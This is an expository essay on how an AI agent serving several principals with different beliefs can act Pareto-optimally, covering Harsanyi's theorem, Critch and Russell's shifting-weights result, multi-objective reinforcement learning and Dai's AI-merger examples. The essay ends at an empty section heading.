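# Pareto-optimal AI agents for principals with differing beliefs

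## Pareto optimality and Harsanyi's theorem for an agent with several principals

An AI agent may have several principals, the people, companies or states on whose behalf it acts, and it has to trade off their interests when they conflict. Welfare economists have long studied this problem for governments, and computer scientists have more recently studied it for robots and software that several parties own or build together. The usual proposal is for the agent to maximize a fixed weighted sum, in which each principal's measure of success is multiplied by a constant and the results are added. The justification is Harsanyi's theorem, which dates from the 1950s. The theorem applies to principals who assign the same probabilities to the same events, but people who share a machine often assign different ones.

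Suppose Alice and Bob own a household robot together. Alice wants it to spend Saturday in the garden, and Bob wants it to repaint the kitchen. No fact about the world would settle this difference in what they want. They may also have different beliefs, for example if Alice is fairly sure it will rain on Saturday and Bob is fairly sure it will stay dry. The weather will show which of them is right, but they have to instruct the robot on Friday, when each judges any set of instructions by the weather he or she expects.

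### Utilities, priors and policies

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The expected utility of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show how to get these utilities from a person's choices among gambles. In their example, someone likes bananas best, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. If the banana has utility 1 and the coconut 0, the strawberry's utility is the probability s at which this person is indifferent between the strawberry and a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise.

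John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that the construction works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two prospects, never ranks prospects in a circle, keeps the same preference between two prospects when each is mixed with the same chance of a third, and treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary, because choosing different ones only multiplies every number by a positive constant and adds another constant, which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

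A robot makes a series of decisions and receives new information between them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, model this kind of task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step, the world is in a state that the agent cannot see directly. For example, the robot cannot see how wet the soil is under a lawn. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, such as a moisture sensor reading, and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The process runs for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

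Each principal has a POMDP. Alice's and Bob's must have the same actions, observations and horizon, because a single robot has to run in both. They may differ in everything else: which states are possible, how likely each one is at the start, what the actions do, what the sensors will show, and the utility function, which measures how good the whole sequence of states is. The first four make up the principal's prior, the probabilities that he or she holds before the agent has observed anything.

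A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history of observations and actions. An example is "Work in the garden, but go in and paint if the sensor reads wet." Principals evaluate a policy ex ante when each judges it by their own prior before the agent starts. Each policy therefore gives Alice an expected utility under her prior and Bob an expected utility under his.

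### The Pareto frontier

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. Critch and Russell use this definition, which is the strong form. The weak form requires only that no other policy would raise every principal's expected utility.

Critch and Russell illustrate the definition with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Alice's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for the whole, and Bob's is the same for his share. Each is therefore indifferent between half the cake for certain and a two-in-three chance of all of it. Assume for now that Alice and Bob agree about every probability. The robot's three actions give the utility pairs (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), with Alice's utility first. The robot can also choose between two policies at random, which gives a pair of expected utilities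 on the straight line between the pairs for those policies.

If we plot Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, the attainable pairs fill a triangle with those three corners. A fair coin toss for the whole cake gives (15, 15), the midpoint of the long lower edge from (0, 30) to (30, 0). Both owners would do better with the split, which gives (20, 20). The Pareto-optimal pairs lie on the other two edges, which meet at that point and together form the Pareto frontier.

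The weak and strong forms differ when one principal can gain without the other losing. Suppose there is also a biscuit, worth 5 to Bob and nothing to Alice. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake and nobody the biscuit, the pair is (30, 0), but if it also gives Bob the biscuit, the pair is (30, 5). The first policy is weakly Pareto optimal because no policy can give Alice more than 30. It is not strongly Pareto optimal because the second policy makes Bob better off and leaves Alice no worse off.

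Weighted sums trace out the same frontier. Let the robot put weight w on Alice's expected utility and 1 − w on Bob's:

| Policy | Alice | Bob | Total at w = 1/4 | Total at w = 1/2 | Total at w = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | 22.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

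The split is best for any w between 1/3 and 2/3. Alice gets the whole cake if w is above 2/3, and Bob gets it if w is below 1/3. No weight makes the coin toss best. At exactly 2/3, the split and the whole cake for Alice tie at 20, as does every lottery between those two options. Ties like this are how a weighted sum reaches the points in the middle of an edge.

The pattern holds in general because of the geometry of the attainable pairs. The agent can randomise, so these pairs form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For any Pareto-optimal pair, the pairs that would be better for both principals lie above it and to its right, and none of them is in the set. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, and here it must pass through the Pareto-optimal pair. The line's slope gives the relative weights. Every attainable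 pair lies on the line or on the opposite side from the better pairs, so none has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal pair. With more than two principals, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

Critch and Russell state as a lemma that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, for some nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The "if" direction can fail when a weight is zero. If all the weight is on Alice, a policy can maximise the sum even though another policy would be better for Bob and no worse for Alice, so it may be only weakly Pareto optimal. Giving every principal a positive weight guarantees Pareto optimality. When there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, every Pareto-optimal policy also maximises a sum with positive weights, because the set of attainable expected utilities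 has flat sides. If the frontier is curved, some Pareto-optimal points may require a zero weight. On a quarter-circle, for example, the point where Alice's utility is highest maximises the weighted sum only if Bob's weight is zero.

### The theorem and its proof

So far the weights describe one policy at a time. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was after something larger, a ranking of all the prospects that a society might face. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give a modern statement of his theorem. The objects to rank are lotteries, each of them a list of outcomes with a probability for every outcome. Suppose that each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the preferences of an observer who ranks lotteries for the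 group satisfy them too. Suppose also that the observer respects the Pareto principle. If all individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer; if some prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. Then for any expected-utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ of the individuals and W of the observer, there are positive constants a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

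W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone ranking the lotteries to use the same probabilities, because those probabilities are part of each lottery's description.

The proof can use the same graph, in which each lottery is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for Alice and Bob. The set of points is again convex because lotteries can be mixed. If two lotteries share a point, Alice and Bob are both indifferent between them, and by the Pareto principle so is the observer. The observer's utility therefore depends only on the point. Because the observer also obeys expected utility theory, the value of a half-and-half mixture is the average of the two lotteries' values. Such a function on a convex set is linear, apart from a constant, so its level lines are straight and parallel. By the second half of the Pareto principle, the function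 rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses, so the weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities are positive. The level line through the observer's favourite lottery is the earlier separating line.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a small example to show why the formula should be a sum and not, say, a product. Alice likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and a coconut is the worst that either could get. The observer's utility is set at zero when both get coconuts. The example compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of their preferred fruit in either gamble, so each is indifferent between the two, and by the Pareto principle the observer must be too. For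 the observer, the first gamble is worth half the value of serving both. The second is worth half the value of serving Alice alone plus half the value of serving Bob alone. The value of serving both therefore equals the value of serving Alice alone plus the value of serving Bob alone. A second use of the Pareto principle shows that the value of serving Alice alone equals her own utility multiplied by a constant.

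The argument assumes that one can recombine people's outcomes freely. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof needed the same assumption and that he made it explicit only in 1992. Other proofs do without it, but they require more complicated algebra, and the weights may not be unique.

The sign of the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depends on which version of the Pareto principle is assumed. Pivato sets out the variants in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the observer only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, the weights can have any sign, so the observer could count Bob's happiness against an outcome. Harsanyi used this condition in 1955, though he suggested a stronger one in a footnote. If the observer must also find a lottery at least as good whenever everyone else does, the weights are nonnegative. If the observer must also count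 a gain to one person, with no loss to anyone, as an improvement, the weights are positive.

Neither people nor machines satisfy such conditions exactly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that the conclusion still holds approximately when violations are small. The paper weakens the Pareto condition so that, if everyone finds x at least as good as y, the decision maker's utility for x may be lower than for y by at most ε. This weaker condition holds if and only if some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with nonnegative weights, stays within ε/2 of the decision maker's utility at every alternative. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, if violations are at most 0.1, the decision maker's utility is within 0.05 of a weighted sum.

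One of Nascimento's examples has three prizes and two people with opposite tastes. The first person cares only about winning prize 1 and the second only about avoiding it, so both are indifferent between prizes 2 and 3. A decision maker who gives prize 3 a utility of 1 and the others 0 completely overrides that shared indifference, and no weighted sum of the two people's utilities approximates the decision maker's well. If prize 2 gets 0.9 instead, the violation shrinks to 0.1 and a weighted sum is a good approximation. The general result guarantees that an agent that nearly respects unanimity nearly maximises some weighted sum, but only when its violations are small relative to the full range of its utility.

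*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) relaxes a different condition, that everyone can compare any two lotteries. Each person has a set of utility functions and considers one lottery at least as good as another only when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The paper requires that if no individual considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group should not either. If there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, this requirement holds exactly when, for any choice of one utility function from each person, some weighted sum of those functions is in the group's set. The linear form therefore still applies when principals cannot compare some lotteries.

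### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's conditions establish that some weights represent the observer's ranking, but they don't determine which weights. Two observers who both respect the Pareto principle can therefore treat Alice and Bob very differently. In the cake example, a robot that splits the cake and one that always gives it to Alice can both satisfy the conditions, as long as Bob's weight is above zero.

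A weight also has no meaning until the scale of each utility function is fixed. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten, so that half a cake is worth 200 to him and a whole one 300, doesn't change his preferences among lotteries. But with equal weights, the totals are now 30 for giving Alice the cake, 220 for splitting it and 300 for giving it to Bob, so the robot gives it to Bob. Dividing Bob's weight by ten restores the split. Even on fixed scales, the weights may not be unique. If Alice and Bob had the same utility function, for example, only the sum of their weights would matter. According to Pivato's summary, the weights are unique up to a common factor if, for every individual, there are two lotteries that he or she ranks differently while everyone else is indifferent between them.

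One remedy is to scale every principal's utilities from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and then weight everybody equally. This would split the cake, but the convention needs its own defence, because a principal with little at stake gets the same scale as one with a great deal at stake. Harsanyi later proposed choosing utility functions that make the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this, and they prefer his earlier view that each observer has his or her own weighting. The two owners of a robot therefore have to agree on the weights before it starts, and Critch and Russell point to bargaining theory for ways to do so.

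The economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper doubt about whether the sum measures anything that matters morally. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents a person's preferences over gambles. If someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, the function rises more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. Mongin and Pivato stress that this second statement only restates the first, and implies nothing about which $500 would please the person more. They think further assumptions could link the function to how much the money would please the person, and that Sen's argument doesn't rule this out. The objection matters little for deciding which policies are efficient, since Pareto optimality depends only on what the principals prefer. It is a problem for anyone who defends a particular set of weights as fair or as best for total welfare.

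### Where shared probabilities enter

The separating-line argument did not need Alice and Bob to agree about the world. Each number in the pair can come from its owner's own prior, and a Pareto-optimal policy will still maximise

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an expectation under Alice's prior and E₂ one under Bob's. The assumption does its work in the next step. If the priors are the same, there is a single expectation E, and the expression equals E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂]. The robot can then behave like one person with one set of beliefs and one utility function. As observations come in it revises the common probabilities in the ordinary way and goes on maximising the same weighted utility, with the same weights, to the end of the horizon. Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's form in this way, as the special case of their own result in which the principals share their beliefs.

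Suppose the cake is either red or green, neither owner cares which, and both put the chance of red at 90%. A policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green has an expected utility of 27 for Alice and 3 for Bob. If the robot instead ignores the colour and gives Alice the whole cake with 70% probability and splits it with 30% probability, Alice still gets 27 and Bob gets 6. Because the owners agree on the odds, the first policy is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin for the whole cake, which is below the Pareto frontier. If Bob assigned a different probability to red, his expected utility from that policy would change, and the policy might no longer be below the frontier.

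Mongin and Pivato mark the boundary with the economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the probabilities are given, as in roulette, while under uncertainty people have to supply their own, as they do at a horse race. The standard theory of uncertainty, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives a utility function and a set of probabilities from each person's choices, but it doesn't require different people's probabilities to agree. Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's conditions contradict one another in this setting whenever two people differ in both tastes and beliefs. By Critch and Russell's theorem, a Pareto-optimal agent must then let its priorities change with what it observes. Alice and Bob's disagreement about Saturday's weather is a case of uncertainty. More discussion need not resolve it, since Critch and Russell assume that the principals already know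 each other's beliefs and see no reason to revise their own any further.

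## The case for a fixed weighted sum of objectives

A fixed weighted sum is the simplest design for an agent with several principals, and Harsanyi's theorem supports it when they have the same beliefs. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how a benevolent AI should combine everyone's preferences, argues that under any other rule, the AI may make a choice that is worse for everyone.

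A fixed weighted sum is also practical. The weights are a few numbers set before the agent acts, so Alice and Bob can read them, argue about them and check later whether the robot kept to them. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that bargaining over a shared machine could then focus on the weights, though he goes on to reject fixed weights for principals whose beliefs differ. Engineers can also train such an agent with existing methods.

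### Multi-objective reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a POMDP whose state the agent can see. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with each one multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A policy's value is its expected return.

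Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a vector, a list with one entry per objective. For a shared robot, the entries can be Alice's reward and Bob's. Suppose an hour of gardening gives (3, 0), an hour of painting gives (0, 3), and an hour of sweeping their shared hall gives (2, 2). Returns and values are vectors too. Vectors have no natural ranking, since (3, 0) is neither better nor worse than (0, 3), so the designer needs a scalarization function to turn each vector into one number. Linear scalarization uses the weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the policy's values for the two principals. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls it by far the most popular choice for multi-objective MDPs.

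Its popularity has a simple mathematical basis. If both principals discount at the same rate, then

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w₁r₁ₜ + w₂r₂ₜ)],

where r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are the rewards at step t. The designer can therefore combine the rewards at each step and pass the result to any single-objective algorithm. With equal weights, gardening and painting are each worth 1.5 an hour and sweeping is worth 2, so the robot sweeps. With a weight of 0.8 on Alice, gardening is worth 2.4, sweeping 2 and painting 0.6, so it gardens.

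*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for using linear weights, this compatibility and how much of the Pareto frontier they can reach. The paper also finds structural limitations when designers combine linear weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Its method, D³PO, addresses these limitations and keeps the linear form. The difficulty thus seems to lie in how the training algorithm uses the weighted sum, not in the choice of a weighted sum as the goal.

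Principals who have not settled on weights can still benefit from the linear form, because a developer can train policies for many weightings in advance. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the convex hull, the set of all policies that are optimal for at least one weighting, from a smaller coverage set that contains at least one optimal policy for every weighting. When policies can randomise, the hull may contain infinitely many policies while a finite coverage set still exists. In the robot example, three policies are enough: garden if Alice's weight is above 2/3, paint if it is below 1/3, and sweep in between. Alice and Bob could watch all three before bargaining.

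### What linear weights can and cannot reach

Linear weights can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose the robot has three deterministic (non-randomised) policies, with values (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Each is Pareto optimal among the three. With weight w on Alice, their totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least 1/2, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, and no weights select (4, 4). The compromise lies in a concave region of the frontier, below the straight line between the extremes. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) calls the inability to find solutions in such regions a fundamental disadvantage of linear scalarization.

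The disadvantage disappears if the agent may randomise. Critch assumes that the agent can draw a random number before or during its first action, use it to choose a policy, and then follow that policy to the end. A fair coin toss between the two extreme policies gives each principal an expected value of 5. Both prefer (5, 5) to the compromise's (4, 4), so the compromise is no longer Pareto optimal and the weighted sum should not select it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that linear weights are guaranteed to reach the whole Pareto frontier only if the agent may use randomised policies.

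Some principals may refuse a lottery or be unable to check that the draw was fair. A designer limited to deterministic policies could use Tchebycheff scalarization, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends over linear weights. It takes the best value each principal could get from any policy, here 10 for both, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from those values. With equal weights, the method picks the compromise (4, 4), because its largest unweighted shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for the extremes.

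Even with randomisation, ties like those in the cake example can leave the choice of policy open. At w = 0.51 the robot gives Alice everything, at w = 0.49 it gives Bob everything, and at w = 1/2 it can flip any coin, fair or biased, to decide. The weights are easy to read, but a small change in them can greatly change what each principal gets. Critch lists this among the open problems of his framework, because principals may want a particular pair of expected utilities and the weights may only determine which flat edge of the frontier contains it. He suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly to make the frontier curved. Alternatively, the principals could specify the coin's odds in their agreement along with the weights.

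### Fairness and non-linear objectives

A coin toss treats Alice and Bob equally before it lands, but afterwards one of them has 10 and the other has nothing. Whether this is fair depends on the order of two operations. The agent can apply a fairness function to the principals' expected returns, or apply the function to the returns that they actually get and take the expectation of the result. Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. For a linear function the order makes no difference. For a non-linear one the two criteria can rank the same policies in opposite ways, as they do here:

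| Policy | Expected returns | Lower expected return | Expected lower return | Product of expected returns | Expected product of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always compromise | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Fair coin between the extremes | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The lower return is that of the worst-off principal. The product, which economists call Nash social welfare, rewards equality because a return near zero for anyone makes the product small. *An Empirical Investigation* also mentions the generalised Gini index, which ranks the principals by return and gives larger weights to the worse off. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the index is about 3.3 for (10, 0) and 4 for (4, 4).

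If the robot repeats a task every weekend with a fresh toss, expected returns are a sensible guide, since over a year Alice and Bob will each come close to their averages. Linear weights are still sufficient in principle, because the best policy by any function that rises with both expected returns is on the Pareto frontier and therefore optimal for some weights. But the designer does not know those weights in advance. A small gain to Alice raises the product V₁V₂ by V₂ per unit, and a small gain to Bob raises it by V₁ per unit, so the right weights depend on the values that training will produce. An algorithm can adjust the weights as it learns and stop when they settle. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* finds that one existing approach to scalarization amounts to this.

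The adjustment takes more data if done naively. Suppose the fairness function adds up the square roots of the principals' expected returns, and the agent estimates a true value of 4 as either 2 or 6 with equal probability. The estimate is right on average, but the average of the square roots is about 1.93 instead of 2. Linear weights would not introduce this bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem for concave functions, whose slope falls as returns rise and which can express fairness or risk aversion. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. Earlier guarantees for concave objectives were significantly worse, but the paper proves that policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction of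 higher value, can match the ordinary rate. This weakens a good argument for linear weights, which was that they need less data.

For a one-time, irreversible decision, Alice and Bob may care more about the returns they actually receive. No set of weights can then express what they want, because the expected lower return and the expected product both favour (4, 4) over the coin toss. Standard algorithms also fail, because they rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the next reward and the discounted value of everything after it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a non-linear function breaks the additivity behind that split. If Alice has received 6 so far and Bob 2, a further reward of 3 raises the product to 30 if it goes to Bob and to 18 if it goes to Alice. If the earlier totals were reversed, the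 reward should go to Alice. The agent therefore has to remember what each principal has already received, even if the state of the house is the same in both cases.

The same paper gives an example of an agent that ignores the problem. The designers want it to reach a threshold on one objective and then take as little time as possible. An algorithm that compares the average values of individual actions settles on a policy that takes the wrong action. The policy the designers wanted is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. That policy also lies off the convex hull, so maximizing a linear weighted sum would not find it either.

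A defender of fixed weights can answer that the expected lower return is the wrong goal, because an agent that chooses (4, 4) rejects a coin toss that both principals prefer ex ante, which violates the Pareto principle. A critic can reply that the toss is certain to leave someone with nothing, and that Alice and Bob may regard this as bad in itself. But if they do, their dislike belongs in their utility functions, and they would no longer both prefer the toss. The disagreement remains when the principals are content with the toss but a third party, such as a regulator, is not.

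### Weights in the fine-tuning of language models

Developers can use the same linear form when they fine-tune a language model, that is, train an existing model further, for several qualities at once. Suppose one reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, rates helpfulness and another rates harmlessness. The two scores form a reward vector, and the developer can add them with fixed weights. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, and this changes how the weights act. If p₀(y) is the original probability of a reply y, β the strength of the penalty, and r₁ and r₂ the scores, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

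p₀(y) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/β).

Suppose three replies have scores (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), are equally likely before tuning, and β = 1. With equal weights, the tuned model gives each extreme reply about 42% of the time and the compromise about 16%, for expected scores of roughly (4.8, 4.8). If the first weight rises to 0.6, the first reply's share rises to about 79% and the other two get about 11% each. The penalty lowers the expected scores slightly, since a coin toss between the extremes would give (5, 5), but it makes the outcome change gradually with the weights and leaves no ties. The model still samples each reply at random, so a user will usually see one of the extremes.

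### Principals who discount the future at different rates

The formula that made linear weights convenient assumed a single discount factor. People differ in how patient they are, and an agent can hold the same beliefs as all its principals and still run into trouble over this. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the difficulty with an agent that has two objectives, work and play. At each step it does one or the other. Playing earns a play reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working earns a work reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights:

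| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so playing for one more day is again best. It never starts work, and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of Markovian rewards for the combined agent, meaning rewards that depend only on the current state and action, avoids this kind of failure in general. The proof uses four axioms. First, each principal's preferences and the agent's satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Second, these preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions are the same as tomorrow's. Third, if every principal is indifferent between two prospects,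 so is the agent. Fourth, two technical conditions ensure that the principals may have any preferences that satisfy the first two axioms, including different discount factors, and that each principal affects the result.

The core of the argument takes only a few lines. Let V₁ and V₂ be the principals' values now, and V₁′ and V₂′ their values from the next step on. By the first and third axioms, the agent's value is a weighted sum, apart from a constant. Splitting off the next reward gives

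w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) + (w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′).

If the agent uses the same weights tomorrow and discounts at its own rate γ, the part that depends on the future must instead equal γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′). The two expressions agree for all possible futures only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. Neither weight is zero, so γ₁ = γ₂ = γ, which contradicts the assumption that the principals may discount differently.

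The same equation implies a remedy, which is for the agent to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after each step. In the example, the weights on play and work both start at 1 and become 0.5 and 0.9 after the first day. On the second day, another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and work forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. The relative weight on work grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step, or about 19 (1.8⁵) over five steps. To track the weights, the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, whereas a record of the full history would have exponentially many possible values.

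This result does less damage to the fixed weighted sum than it first appears to, because the weights on the principals' utilities for the whole course of events never change, and the agent carries out the plan that was best by those weights at the start. The weight on each principal's *remaining* value does have to change, because the patient principal still cares about the distant future, while the impatient one has discounted it almost to nothing. Anyone who knows the discount factors can work out the whole schedule of these changes in advance. Pitis reads the result as a justification for ordinary linear scalarization when all objectives share a discount factor, and criticises earlier work on merging tasks for assuming this without argument.

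The remedy leaves two questions open. The first is what the agent's own discount factor should be, which the axioms do not determine. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer merely because it seems to work. The second is whether the agent should follow its original plan forever. Dynamic consistency in effect makes the first period's preferences govern all later periods, so an agent that serves several generations would keep carrying out the wishes of people long dead.

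Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the accumulated weights, in proportion η, with the weights the current generation would choose afresh, in proportion 1 − η. He tests it on a version of the example in which a preference for constant play changes over ten steps into a preference for occasional play. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 to the first decision maker. With η = 0, it plays for five steps and then switches to playing once every ten steps, which is worth 2.635. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten steps, which is worth 3.105. The first decision maker then keeps about 97% of the best attainable value, and later ones get a schedule that suits them. However, the agent is somewhat inconsistent over time, so it departs somewhat from the plan the original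 principals agreed to.

Pitis extends the argument to agents that choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, much as the tuned language model above does. He offers this extension for practical use and does not claim that rationality requires it.

### Merging two AIs into one

The weighted sum also appears in informal discussions of how advanced AI systems might cooperate. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, compared two AIs with two companies that could either trade or merge. Trade involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side knows things that the other doesn't. A merger of companies avoids some of these problems but creates new ones, since managers and employees have interests of their own. Two AIs could instead build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions,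 and give it all their information and assets. They would need to check the new AI only once, during construction. Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one like this. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post that restates a result by Stuart Armstrong, similarly argues that a single agent with several values should maximise the expectation of a linear combination of them.

Less than two months later, Dai gave two cases in which the AIs would refuse the merger. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes the first. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Suppose a merged AI would succeed with probability 0.98 if it pursued paperclips and 0.97 if it pursued staples. With equal weights it always pursues paperclips, so the staple AI gets nothing and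 will not agree to merge. Dai argued that the two AIs need a lottery, but an expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a lottery between two options to both of those options.

The initial random draw in Critch's model deals with this case. The two AIs toss a fair coin and then build a successor that pursues the winner's goal, which gives them chances of 0.49 and 0.485. This lottery maximises a weighted sum if the paperclip AI's weight is about 0.497, because pursuing either goal then gives the same weighted sum. As in the example with values of 10 and 0, the AIs have to agree on the coin as well as the weights, and they need a way to enforce the result on the loser.

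In Dai's second case, the AIs have different beliefs, and a coin toss does not help. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each is 90% confident in a different combination. Acting alone, each would try its guess, since the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. Dai had specified in the first message that a merged AI would average both priors and utilities. The merged AI would therefore give each guess a probability of 0.45 and value an attempt at 1.35, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

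Pitis defends the weighted sum for principals with differing beliefs by proposing that the agent judge everyone's interests by one set of probabilities, for example its own. He points out that a bargain based on the principals' separate beliefs can turn out worse for the group if the agent knows more than they do. That is a good reason for principals to learn what the agent knows before they settle on a policy. It doesn't help the two AIs at the safe, who have no better-informed third party to consult and each expect to lose from the merger. Both would accept a successor that tried both combinations and used the contents for whichever AI had guessed right, since each expects 2.7 from that successor under its own prior.

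## The case for weights that follow predictive accuracy

In Dai's safe example, both AIs would accept a successor that gives the contents to whichever of them guessed the combination. Critch proved more generally that when principals have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal agent shifts priority, as observations come in, towards the principals who assigned those observations a higher probability. Critch and Russell published a second version of the proof the same year. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) then named the framework in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and studied how a simple agent of this kind behaves.

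In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch described the theorem as easy linear algebra and thought it was special only because somebody had bothered to consider the question. He guessed that nobody had done so earlier because researchers on sequential decisions seldom studied disagreement, while researchers on disagreement mostly analysed a single moment rather than a process over time.

### Regrouping the weighted sum

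By the separating-line argument, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some nonnegative weights, where E₁ uses Alice's prior and E₂ uses Bob's. Both expectations are taken before the agent observes anything. Their weights stay fixed, but how much each principal's interests count changes once the agent has seen something. The cake example shows why.

Suppose again that the cake is either red or green and that neither owner cares which. This time Alice puts the chance of red at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%. The robot will see the colour before it cuts the cake. Write a(red) and a(green) for the utility that a policy gives Alice in each case, and b(red) and b(green) for Bob's. The weighted sum is

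w₁[0.9a(red) + 0.1a(green)] + w₂[0.1b(red) + 0.9b(green)].

Collecting the terms by colour instead of by owner gives

[0.9w₁a(red) + 0.1w₂b(red)] + [0.1w₁a(green) + 0.9w₂b(green)].

The robot's choice for a red cake affects only the first bracket and its choice for a green cake affects only the second, so it can maximise each bracket separately. If the weights start out equal, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's when the cake is red, and the reverse holds when it is green. This shift arises without a reward for accuracy in the objective, because on Friday Alice cares mostly about what happens to a red cake and Bob mostly about what happens to a green one.

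### The hidden coin

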